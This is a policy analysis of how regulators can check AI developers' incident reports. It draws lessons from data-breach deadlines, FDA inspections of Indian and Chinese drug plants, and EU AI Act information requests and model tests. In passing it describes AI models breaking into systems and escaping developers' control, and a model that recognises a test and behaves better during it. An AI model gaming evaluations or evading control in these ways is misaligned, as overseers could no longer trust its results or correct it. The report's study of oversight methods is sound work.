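None of these figures compares the same companies before and after a new deadline, so they can't show how much deadlines shorten delays. Healthcare's relatively fast reporting of ransomware fits the idea that a national limit helps, but health organisations differ from law firms in many other ways. Washington State cut its limit to 30 days in March 2020, and the attorney general's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024) recommends cutting it further, to three days. The report's main argument for speed is that delay harms consumers. It cites a 2006 survey in which 30% of identity-theft victims who took six months or more to discover the misuse had to spend at least $1,000, compared with 10% of those who discovered it sooner.

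The evidence that companies delay before the notification clock starts comes from individual cases. OSF Healthcare identified a ransomware attack in 2021 but notified no one until its forensic investigation was finished. The wait lasted 110 days and led to an HHS investigation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Notification of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule* (2026). OSF was late because the health rule counts from discovery. Under a rule that counts from the company's own decision, it could have argued that the clock had only just started.

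### Twitter's late notification, day by day

In 2020, the Irish Data Protection Commission found that Twitter had missed a 72-hour notification deadline, although the company believed it had reported within a day. A software fault had made some users' protected tweets public when they changed their email address on an Android phone. Twitter International Company, based in Dublin, was legally responsible for European users' data, but its American parent, Twitter Inc., handled the data on its behalf. The dates below come from the Commission's decision, *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020).

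| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | A contractor that screens bug reports for Twitter Inc. receives a report of the fault |
| 29 December | The contractor rates the fault as low risk and passes it to Twitter Inc. |
| 30 December to 1 January | Nobody on Twitter Inc.'s security team reviews it over the holidays |
| 2 January 2019 | The security team decides that the fault may be a privacy problem |
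| 3 January | Twitter Inc.'s lawyers conclude that it may be a personal data breach |
| 4 January | Twitter Inc. starts its incident procedure, but staff fail to add the data protection officer |
| 7 January, 18:00 GMT | The officer hears of the breach at a weekly meeting |
| 8 January, 18:08 GMT | The Dublin company notifies the Commission |

Twitter argued that the Dublin company became aware of the breach only on 7 January, when the data protection officer heard about it, and so took about 24 hours to report it. The Commission decided that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, which meant the 72-hour deadline had passed by the morning of 7 January. The Commission also rejected the holidays as an excuse, because Twitter's service kept running through them.

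The Commission's reasoning matters for any company that works in one country and reports in another. If the notification period had started only when the American parent told its Irish subsidiary about the breach, the group could have delayed the deadline through its own poor communication. The Commission held that this would undermine the duty to notify, according to its summary, *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)*.

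The Commission needed several rounds of questions to establish the dates. Twitter first told it that the contractor's delay in December departed from the agreed process, but later said the delay was within the contract. Twitter's accounts also differed on whether the security team consulted the lawyers on 2 or 3 January. The Commission found a separate violation in Twitter's records, which didn't explain the delay or how the company had assessed the risk to users. It fined Twitter $500,000 (about €450,000), after the European Data Protection Board told the Commission to raise its proposed fine. The decision came 23 months after the notification.

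### The deadlines for AI incidents

The most detailed AI deadlines are in the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act itself gives no number of days for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Event | Time limit | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
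| Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
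| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | See below |

The Code's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances". A signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, but the deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement. The Future of Life Institute takes awareness to include reasonable suspicion, which would start the period before the signatory has proof. A developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, is subject only to the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

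Both American laws may give developers leeway beyond the stated deadlines. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering only events that have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, and one kind of deceptive behaviour by a model. In New York, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 started the 72-hour period when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed an agreed version that December, her office described the period as starting once the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That would give the developer more control over when the period starts.

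The AI Act sets notification deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 73 gives them 15 days in general, 10 for a possible death, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A model developer isn't subject to these deadlines merely because someone has built a high-risk system on its model.

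### Where an AI developer can lawfully wait

Notification deadlines don't start running until the developer detects the incident. Signatories to the Code are supposed to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for outsiders to report problems, but the Code doesn't specify how often they must look. A developer that reviews its agents' logs once a month could lawfully learn of a break-in four weeks after it happened.

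After detecting an event, the developer has to work out whether its own model was involved and whether the event was serious enough to report. Both can take time, and the Code's deadline starts running only once the developer knows its model was involved. OpenAI discovered its models' role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so on a literal reading its five days ended on 25 July. If the AI Office adopted the Irish regulator's approach, it could instead count from the date when OpenAI ought to have known, and the earlier warning signs would matter much more. No EU court has ruled on whether that approach applies to AI incidents.

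The second question also gives developers room for judgement because the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins noted when it came out. OpenAI's governance framework first describes how staff triage, investigate, escalate and fix an incident, then addresses whether the law requires a report. It doesn't say that the legal analysis must wait for the technical work to finish, but a company that followed the steps in that order would repeat OSF Healthcare's mistake.

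Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories should include related patterns of near misses in a serious-incident report, and a near miss can require an update to the Model Report within a reasonable time. If a model gains control of a hospital's network and engineers stop it before any serious breach or harm occurs, a signatory could argue that the five-day deadline doesn't apply.

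Once a developer knows that it must report, it has little time to wait. The deadlines are upper limits, and signatories also promise to report "without undue delay", so a developer that had everything ready on day one might struggle to justify waiting until day five.

The AI Office may find it hard to check any of this. The Code requires reports to give the incident's start and end dates, but not the date the developer became aware of its model's involvement, so an official could read a complete report and be unable to tell whether it arrived on time. The Irish regulator asked companies on its form why they had missed the 72-hour limit, and Twitter's answer helped prompt the inquiry. The AI Office could ask developers for the date they became aware and the internal messages that support it.

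The length of the last interval is almost entirely up to the developer, because the Code doesn't require signatories to publish incident reports. A developer can notify the EU on time and tell the public months later, perhaps on a day when other news will draw attention away from the incident.

### Short deadlines and thin first reports

The usual objection to very short deadlines is that companies don't yet know what happened. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* accepts that they need time to investigate how far a breach extends and what harm it may cause. In its first form, Twitter didn't say how many people the fault had affected, and said it would not inform them. It also gave the wrong year for a key date and used "we" for both the Irish and American companies, which confused the investigator. Eight days later, in an updated form, Twitter reported 88,726 affected users in Europe and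 said it would notify users the next day.

Some first reports contain figures that the company hasn't counted. HIPAA Journal explains that some health organisations meet the 60-day limit by reporting 500 or 501 affected people as a placeholder until they finish reviewing their documents. *ENFORCEMENT How does HHS follow up on reports that 500 were affected* counts more than 55 such reports in 2023. A few may have been accurate, but a database that records these figures as final counts will badly understate some breaches.

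Yahng, an American lawyer, objects more broadly to judging a delay by its length alone. He argues that doing so exposes companies to costly liability and puts consumers' identities at risk, and that courts should examine how a company investigated before they call its delay unreasonable. This test would be fairer to a careful company but difficult for a foreign authority to apply, because the authority would have to reconstruct an investigation inside a company in another country. Under a fixed deadline, it would have to establish only two dates.

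The usual compromise is staged reporting, in which the company gives notice quickly, states what it doesn't yet know, and adds the rest later. The GDPR and Article 73 of the AI Act both allow this. The Code requires it, leaving the root-cause analysis out of the first report and having the developer record any other gaps. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

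Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model caused a serious cybersecurity breach. Its first report is due by 6 March, and if it files that day, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, it has until 29 June to send the final report. The AI Office would know about the breach within five days but might wait 120 days for a full explanation of why it happened. The wait could be longer, because the Code treats an incident as resolved only after the developer has adopted corrective measures, and it sets no deadline for adopting them.

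Staged reporting works only if someone asks for the missing facts. The Irish regulator wrote to Twitter for missing information three days after the company submitted its first form, and had the number of affected users five days later. For an AI incident, the first report could contain little more than the model's name, the suspected harm and the date staff first noticed it. A developer can supply this within two days without guessing at the cause.

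## How the FDA inspects foreign drug plants and what it found in India and China

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent decades checking what companies abroad report about their own products. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 58% of the plants registered to make drugs for the American market were overseas as of September 2023. The FDA's experience with those plants, above all in India and China, is probably the best evidence on how companies falsify reports to a foreign authority and which checks catch them.

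### What a manufacturer submits

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States sends the FDA an application with its own manufacturing records and test results. These should show that the copy contains the right amount of the active ingredient, that the body absorbs it as it does the original, and that it stays stable until its expiry date. After approval, the company files annual reports and must report any significant quality problem in a marketed drug within three working days. The FDA received 4,059 initial reports of such problems in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*.

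The company, or a laboratory it pays, produces nearly all of this evidence. The FDA tests some drugs itself, but it can't repeat a stability study lasting two or three years for every product, so it has to judge whether the company's records are genuine. Checking those records is one purpose of a preapproval inspection, which the FDA may carry out before it approves a drug. It also makes routine surveillance inspections of plants whose drugs are already on sale, and "for-cause" inspections in response to a complaint or an earlier finding.

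### How a foreign inspection runs

The FDA ranks plants by risk for routine surveillance inspections. For fiscal year 2020, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), it had about 4,200 plants on its list and enough staff for 1,500 of these inspections. It assigned 450 to plants where it considered an inspection mandatory, because it had never inspected them or hadn't done so in five years, and the other 1,050 to the plants with the highest risk scores.

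In the United States, FDA investigators usually arrive unannounced during working hours, ask for the most senior person on site and hand over a formal notice of inspection. Abroad, they issue this notice only at US military facilities, according to *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025). American law gives them no right to enter a foreign plant, but companies let them in because the FDA can keep a company's drugs out of the United States if the company refuses inspection.

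Once inside, the investigators watch production, read procedures and records, and discuss their findings with managers each day (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*). They often learn the most in the laboratory. The instruments that measure a drug's purity save a file for every run, and their software keeps an audit trail, a log of who ran, changed or deleted each test and when. Investigators can compare the results the company reported with these raw files.

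Inspectors finish by giving the company a written list of problems, called a Form 483, and the company normally has 15 working days to reply. The FDA then puts the inspection in one of three classes: no action, voluntary action by the company, or official action. The last class, called a "serious finding" below, can lead to a public warning letter and an import alert, which lets border officials detain a plant's drugs without examining each shipment.

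The FDA can also withhold approval of new products. It reviewed nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a plant. By May 2026, it had turned down 12% of them, at least temporarily, because of concerns about the plant.

### What falsified records look like

Most falsification leaves a trace at the plant that the FDA couldn't see in the documents it received.

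| Practice | What the FDA receives | What can expose it at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test until the drug passes | One passing result | Earlier runs of the same sample in the instrument's files |
| Deleting bad results | A complete-looking set of good results | Deletions in the audit trail, gaps in file numbers |
| Backdating | A test carried out on the date it was due | The instrument's own time stamp |
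| Inventing data | Plausible results | Identical curves for different batches, no record of a sample |
| Explaining a failure away | A failure put down to laboratory error | No investigation that supports the explanation |

In June 2015, investigators found that staff at Zhejiang Medicine, a Chinese maker of drug ingredients, had tested samples unofficially before running the tests they reported. The unofficial results showed signs of unknown substances that might have put the batches outside their specification, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Similarly, an AI developer could run a safety evaluation several times and publish only the best result. The reported test may be genuine, so repeating it wouldn't necessarily reveal anything wrong.

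In 2013, an FDA investigator at a Wockhardt drug plant in Waluj, India, found torn-up production records in a bag that an employee was trying to get rid of.

Other cases are harder to classify as either poor science or deliberate deception. Cadila, another Indian company, wrote five reports in 2014 on failed tests of warfarin, a blood thinner, without naming a cause or a remedy. BioPharma Dive reports that Cadila told the FDA it would suspend production, resumed two months later and then had further failures. An FDA investigator doesn't have to prove intent in such cases, because failing to investigate a bad result is itself a violation.

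American companies have these problems too. The FDA issued 50 warning letters over drug manufacturing in 2015, and 27 of them went to American compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. But 19 of the other 23 followed inspections abroad, according to Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015 FDA* (2018).

### Ranbaxy

The FDA learned of its most notorious case of foreign drug fraud from an insider. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers, investigated the data his company had sent to regulators around the world. He found that Ranbaxy had invented results or couldn't support them for products sold in dozens of countries. His superior took the findings to the board, which did not correct the record with regulators. Thakur left, and in August 2005 he wrote to the FDA under a false name.

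The FDA inspected two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants in early 2006. It banned imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs in September 2008, three years after Thakur's first message. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million settled civil claims. Thakur received nearly $49 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

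The subsidiary admitted making false statements about stability tests, which show how a drug ages and must be run at set intervals, often three months apart. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and had run several on the same day or within a few days of each other. It had also kept samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods without telling the FDA. Some of the test results may have been accurate, but with false dates they couldn't show how the drugs aged. The subsidiary also admitted reporting failed batches late.

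The FDA could confirm the fraud because the plants held records that contradicted the reports. But it had approved Ranbaxy's products for years without noticing the fraud, and it knew where to look only after Thakur told it. The penalty didn't fix the company quickly. *Can FDA get tough?* (Silverman, 2013) noted that the FDA issued another import alert against Ranbaxy within months of the guilty plea.

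### China's order to check clinical trial data

The largest known correction of reports to a drug regulator resulted from an order that China's drug regulator issued on 22 July 2015. It told the applicants behind 1,622 pending drug applications to check their clinical trial data against the original records within about a month. Applicants could withdraw an application if they found a problem. The regulator would inspect the remaining applications and penalise applicants it caught falsifying data, including by refusing their new applications.

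By the August deadline, applicants had withdrawn about a fifth of the applications. Most of the remaining applicants stood by their data. Withdrawals rose sharply after the inspections began. Over the following year, companies withdrew, or the regulator rejected, roughly 80% of the applications that depended on trial data.

This does not prove that 80% of Chinese trial data were fraudulent, although news reports often said it did. A company might withdraw because a hospital had lost its records, the trial was sloppy, or a minor generic wasn't worth the cost of defending. Withdrawing was also much safer than being inspected, so even an applicant with mostly sound data had a reason to withdraw. No published breakdown separates these motives from fraud.

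The timing is more informative than the total, because the companies had already reviewed and vouched for their data when the inspections started, and many then changed their minds without learning anything new about their trials. This fits well with the theory of self-reporting, in which offering a way out without penalty works best when those who don't take it face a serious chance of discovery. It is weaker evidence about foreign authorities, because the Chinese regulator was mostly checking trials in Chinese hospitals, where it could send inspectors freely.

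### What advance notice does

For most of its history the FDA gave foreign plants far more warning than American ones. GAO found in 2019 that domestic inspections were almost always unannounced, while foreign plants could get up to 12 weeks' notice. Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out that the law didn't require this. The FDA gave notice because its investigators needed visas, transport and translators, and because a wasted trip to India costs much more than a wasted domestic one.

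Advance notice gives a plant time to fix faults, which is good for patients, though the faults may return when the investigators leave. It also gives a dishonest plant time to remove evidence. Investigators told GAO that announcing a visit made it harder to see how a plant operated from day to day. Surprise should matter most for things staff can clean or remove, such as dirty equipment or loose papers, and less for a secure audit trail, which would record any changes they made.

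From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut the notice it gave before inspections in India to one business day or less. Early targets included Sun Pharma and Dr Reddy's plants, according to *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of serious findings rose by almost 60% during the initiative.

Industry figures show a similar pattern. In 2014, 26% of inspections in India led to serious findings, according to data from an Indian industry group and McKinsey republished by IBEF, an Indian trade-promotion body. The global share that year was 6%, according to Business Standard. By 2017, after the initiative had ended, the Indian share had fallen to 8% of 192 inspections, according to Citeline's *Signs Of Improving FDA Inspection Outcomes At Indian Sites*.

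But the FDA was also pursuing Indian companies harder in 2014 because of Ranbaxy and similar cases, so it may have chosen worse plants to visit. Indian companies then spent heavily on compliance, which could explain much of the later fall. According to GAO's 2022 report, the FDA ended the initiative partly because it had no proper protocol or criteria for evaluating it. Surprise visits therefore probably find more problems, but the 60% figure is a poor estimate of how many more.

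The FDA started again in March 2022 with a better design. It plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across India and China, counting a visit as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less. If the true rate of serious findings were 15% with notice and 24% without it, a trial of this size would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were half as large, the chance would be about one in four.

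By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 of the 500 inspections, and only 32 of those were announced. Sweeney put the pilot at about 61% complete in October 2025, and Eglovitch put it at about 62% in March 2026. The FDA has not published a comparison of the results.

### Staffing, interpreters and the pandemic

A shortage of investigators limits the FDA's capacity for unannounced inspections. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in its India office and seven of the nine in its China office were vacant. Across the whole drug inspectorate, the FDA had hired 105 people into its general pool since October 2021 and lost 105. GAO lists travel, pay, workload and poor training among the reasons they left. The FDA also decided, for safety, to send two investigators on each unannounced visit instead of the usual one, so each visit takes up more of its limited staff.

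FDA investigators often relied on the company they were inspecting to translate. A company interpreter can soften an employee's answer or warn the employee that a question is dangerous, and an investigator who doesn't speak the language might not notice. The FDA designed a separate pilot in China to compare company interpreters with independent ones from the State Department, but as of May 2024 the agency did not expect to start it before October.

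The pandemic then almost stopped foreign inspections. The FDA carried out three from March to the start of October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same period of each of the previous two years.

| Fiscal year | India | China | All foreign countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 305 | 167 | 977 |
| 2020 | 155 | 30 | 374 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 59 |
| 2022 | 83 | 17 | 276 |
| 2023 | 212 | 90 | 621 |

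Even in 2023, the FDA made 90 inspections in China, where it listed 487 plants. At that rate, each plant would be visited about once every five years on average. The FDA filled part of the gap by requesting records and using video, but a company that chooses what to show on video is in effect still reporting on itself. According to GAO's 2022 report, neither method can replace a surveillance inspection.

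The gap also skewed which plants the FDA inspected later. More than 80% of the surveillance inspections planned for fiscal year 2022 were at plants the agency had never inspected or had not inspected in five years, up from 30% two years earlier. This left little capacity to inspect the plants ranked most dangerous by its risk model.

### Since May 2025

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The agency also promised to clarify that investigators must refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

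Unannounced inspections have since become more common. The FDA (2026) reported in August that the unannounced share of inspections by its foreign offices had risen from 47% to 87% in India and from 19% to 61% in China. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* confirms that the number of unannounced inspections rose further that year. But the foreign offices do only some of the inspections. GAO found in 2019 that they carried out 10% of those in India and 27% of those in China, and that staff from the United States did the rest.

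The number of foreign inspections hardly changed at first. The FDA made 546 surveillance and for-cause inspections of foreign drug plants in fiscal year 2025, up from 540 the year before, while its domestic total rose from 432 to 702. It had laid off nearly 70 people who handled travel and logistics, according to OR Manager's *FDA inspections slow as support staff layoffs strain overseas oversight* (2025), though Malis, Dailey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of Foreign-Made Medications in Question After FDA Layoffs*, report that it rehired some. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that foreign food inspections, which the May announcement also covered, were at their lowest in 2025 since 2011, apart from the pandemic.

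It is harder to tell whether the new visits find more. In the May announcement, the FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms were warned. Its drug figures for fiscal year 2025, which include a few inspections by European regulators, do not match that claim.

| Location | Inspections | Serious findings |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 702 | 21.6% |
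| India | 207 | 17.9% |
| China | 163 | 8.0% |
| Europe | 103 | 10.7% |

Both statements may be true, since the announcement covered food and other products as well as drugs, and probably earlier years too. FDA Law Blog found higher rates of serious findings in India and China than in the United States over nine years of selected drug inspections. But the rate in the table isn't a reliable measure of honesty. China's 8.0% could mean that its plants are good, that the FDA happened to visit the better ones, or that plants with advance notice and their own interpreters are good at passing inspections. A regulator can't tell which explanation is right without inspecting some plants at random and without notice.

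### Whether drugs made abroad are less safe

In Joon Noh, John Gray and colleagues (2025) looked at patient outcomes rather than plant conditions. They compared reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation or death, for generic drugs made in the United States with reports for equivalent generics made in emerging economies, mostly India. The Indian drugs had 54% more such reports. Older generics, which face the strongest price competition, accounted for most of the difference.

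The result is worrying, but the study couldn't randomly assign drugs to patients. Doctors and patients submit reports to the database voluntarily, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The study matched drugs by ingredient, dose and form, which rules out many alternative explanations, but not differences in who takes each version or how readily they report problems.

Laboratory tests look more reassuring. Adam Fisher and colleagues at the FDA tested 252 samples of drugs that are difficult to manufacture and found in 2020 that all of them met American standards, wherever they were made. However, even if the samples had been random, finding no failures among 252 would be consistent with a defect rate of up to about 1.2% in the overall supply. Both findings could be right if most foreign drugs are fine and a small number of bad batches cause most of the harm. Neither finding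 shows how much of any difference comes from false records, since a factory with honest records can also make poor drugs.

### What carries over to AI developers

The FDA's most useful practice is to compare a summary with the raw records behind it. AI evaluations also run on computers that can log every attempt, so an authority could look for unreported runs behind a reassuring score, much as investigators did at Zhejiang Medicine. The developer would have to keep failed and abandoned runs as well as the ones it reports, in a log it can't edit undetected. Whether anyone has the power to ask for this depends on the rules on information requests and access to developers' offices.

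Authorities could also rely on each other's work. The FDA accepts some inspections by EU, British and Swiss regulators in place of its own, and used 69 of them in fiscal year 2025 when deciding on drug applications. A similar agreement between CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office would spare developers repeated tests and give the AI Office evidence from people closer to the company. But the FDA first had to determine that its partners were competent, and a home government that treats a model as a security asset may not want to share its findings.

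The drug rules also define failure. A tablet with too little active ingredient is outside its specification, whatever the manufacturer thinks of the risk. Few AI tests have an agreed pass mark, so an inspector with full access to the logs could still disagree with the developer about whether a result was bad.

The FDA's sanctions work because drugs are physical goods. The agency can buy a packet in an American pharmacy, test it and stop the next shipment at the port. The AI Office can test a released model and, since August 2026, order it off the market. But a developer can change the model behind an online service overnight, so officials may learn little about the next version from testing the current one. They also can't stop a model at the border if the company uses it only internally. Sanctions are also harder to impose when people depend on the product. The FDA has repeatedly exempted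 drugs from import bans because American patients had no other supply, and European businesses that rely on a particular model would put similar pressure on EU officials.

Finally, the FDA can inspect foreign plants only as long as the host country allows it. FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge* reports that Indian officials accused the FDA of inspecting plants without Indian inspectors present, contrary to a 2014 agreement. The FDA denied breaking the agreement. In China, new visa procedures and laws on espionage and national security slowed the pilot program of unannounced inspections. Companies can also refuse requests for records, as two Chinese ingredient makers recently did; both received warning letters, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*. India and China have mostly accepted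 American inspectors because they want to sell drugs to Americans. The US government has less reason to accept European inspectors at OpenAI or Anthropic, particularly if it considers what they would see a military secret.

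## Information requests, model tests and evaluators inside AI companies

Since August 2026 the European AI Office has had the power to run spot checks, verifying selected parts of a developer's report at a time or on a point the developer can't predict. It can demand documents and written answers, and it can test a model itself. But its officials can't enter OpenAI's offices to inspect them, as American investigators do at Indian drug plants. Hungary's government and Anthropic's chief executive have both proposed going further by stationing evaluators inside the companies.

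### How many claims to check

Suppose a Model Report contains 60 claims that officials could check, and 3 of them are false. If officials pick 10 claims at random, the chance that they miss all three false ones is

(50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57

If three of 60 claims are false and officials check ten at random, they have about a 43% chance of finding at least one false claim (1 − 50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58). Checking 30 claims raises this to about 88%, and they need to check 38 to reach 95%. If only one claim is false, ten random checks find it 17% of the time.

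These figures assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If a check does so only half the time, ten checks have about a 23% chance of catching at least one of the three false claims.

Officials can do better by choosing which claims to check according to risk, because a developer has little reason to lie about most of what it reports. They could pick the 15 claims that matter most to whether the model can go on sale, such as those about its hacking ability. If all three false claims are in that group, checking ten of the 15 will find at least one about 98% of the time. If only one is, the chance of finding it is 67%, which is still higher than with random selection.

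Developers might learn which claims officials tend to check and mislead them on others. Officials could guard against this by checking eight of the 15 risky claims and two of the other 45. They would then have a 92% chance of finding at least one false claim if all the false claims were in the risky group, and a 13% chance if none were.

The developer must not know which claims will be checked before it files its report. Otherwise it could make sure that those ten were accurate, and officials would learn nothing about the other 50. Not knowing also deters false reporting. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report bad news, honesty was the better choice only if discovery was more likely than not. With three false claims in the report, ten random checks would not make discovery that likely, but 30 would.

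If a developer leaves out a test, officials can't find it by sampling the developer's claims. They have to sample from a fuller record, such as the logs of every test run. As soon as each test ends, the developer could send the AI Office a digital fingerprint of the log. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the log, and it changes if anyone edits the log. Months later, officials could ask for a few of the logs and check that they match their fingerprints, without having held the sensitive contents in the meantime.

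### Written requests

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission send a developer a request for information, a formal demand for the documentation the developer must keep and anything else needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

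Information requests cost little because officials need no testing laboratory or travel to send them. They are also the best of the three methods for finding out about the past. An internal message can show when the developer's staff first noticed a break-in, which testing a model can't do. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Interviews could expose differences between what engineers saw and what the company's lawyers wrote.

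The main weakness of an information request is that the developer knows what officials are checking while it writes the answer. It can also read the question narrowly. If officials had asked OpenAI how many security incidents its models had caused, it could have left out the German wiki case, which it classed as a research finding. Officials would do better to ask for specific records, such as every internal alert about a model's unauthorised internet use between two dates. Even then, they may not know whether they received every record unless someone outside the company has copies.

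### What the AI Office has asked since August

The first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that they were more complex than the title suggests, and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the subjects of the requests on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She didn't name the recipients, but said the Commission had not written to some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

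| Sent | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection of models against theft by people or by AI; access for outside evaluators; use of outside safety advice; monitoring after release |
| August 2026 | More than 30 AI companies | Compliance with EU copyright rules |
| October 2026, according to Bloomberg | OpenAI and Anthropic | Details of the summer's break-ins; whether they affected organisations in the EU |

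The October requests were most likely separate from the August ones, though later coverage makes this hard to tell. The August questions concerned developers' general practices, while the October ones concerned particular break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays the October date and subjects from a Bloomberg report. The confusion probably arose because Virkkunen, in speeches on 9 and 14 October, listed much the same subjects as in August. Also on 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and had sent them formal requests. Constantin combined the speeches and the Euronews report in a single story.

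It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic also received the August questions. Both could have been among the developers the Commission skipped because it was already talking to them. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported on 10 October that Virkkunen had said in an interview that requests had already gone to both companies and to some Chinese ones. Those requests could have been sent in August or as late as the first days of October. The Commission's question about the number of incidents, reported in November, may have been a follow-up or part of the October request.

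The Chinese recipients could be an early test of how far Article 91 reaches, since they may need Beijing's permission to hand over internal records. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Both accounts could be true, because officials can prepare a case before they decide to open it. Opening proceedings wouldn't mean either company had lied or broken the law. Nobody has published the replies, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies disclosed anything they had held back.

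### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives two grounds. The office can test a model to assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so written questions normally come first. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the AI Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

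Article 92 covers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send a model questions and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, if it suits the aims of the evaluation, and the developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the work.

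| Access | What officials could learn | How they could still be misled |
|---|---|---|
| API | Whether the model reproduces the reported results | The company supplies a safer version or blocks dangerous questions |
| Internal access | What the model can do without its safeguards | The company doesn't mention a more capable version |
| Model weights and hosting systems | Whether the model under test is the one customers use | The company switches versions after the test |
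| Source code | How the safeguards and the company's own tests work | The code doesn't show how managers interpreted the results |

The Commission can also make a developer turn off any logging of the testers' activity, as far as the evaluation requires. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to pass them, or adjust its filters during the test.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has used Article 92. The spokesperson's statement implies that the office had not done so with OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, and ENISA obtained Mythos 5 by agreement.

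Even an honest developer may give officials a model that differs from the one in use, because companies often change the filters and instructions around a model without changing its name. Officials could open an ordinary customer account under another name, ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. This wouldn't work for a model the company uses only internally.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere, so a good result can mislead officials without anyone at the company intending it. Evaluators can sometimes catch this because some models mention the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) says OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. Tests that closely resemble real work should help, though officials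 can't be sure that the model was fooled.

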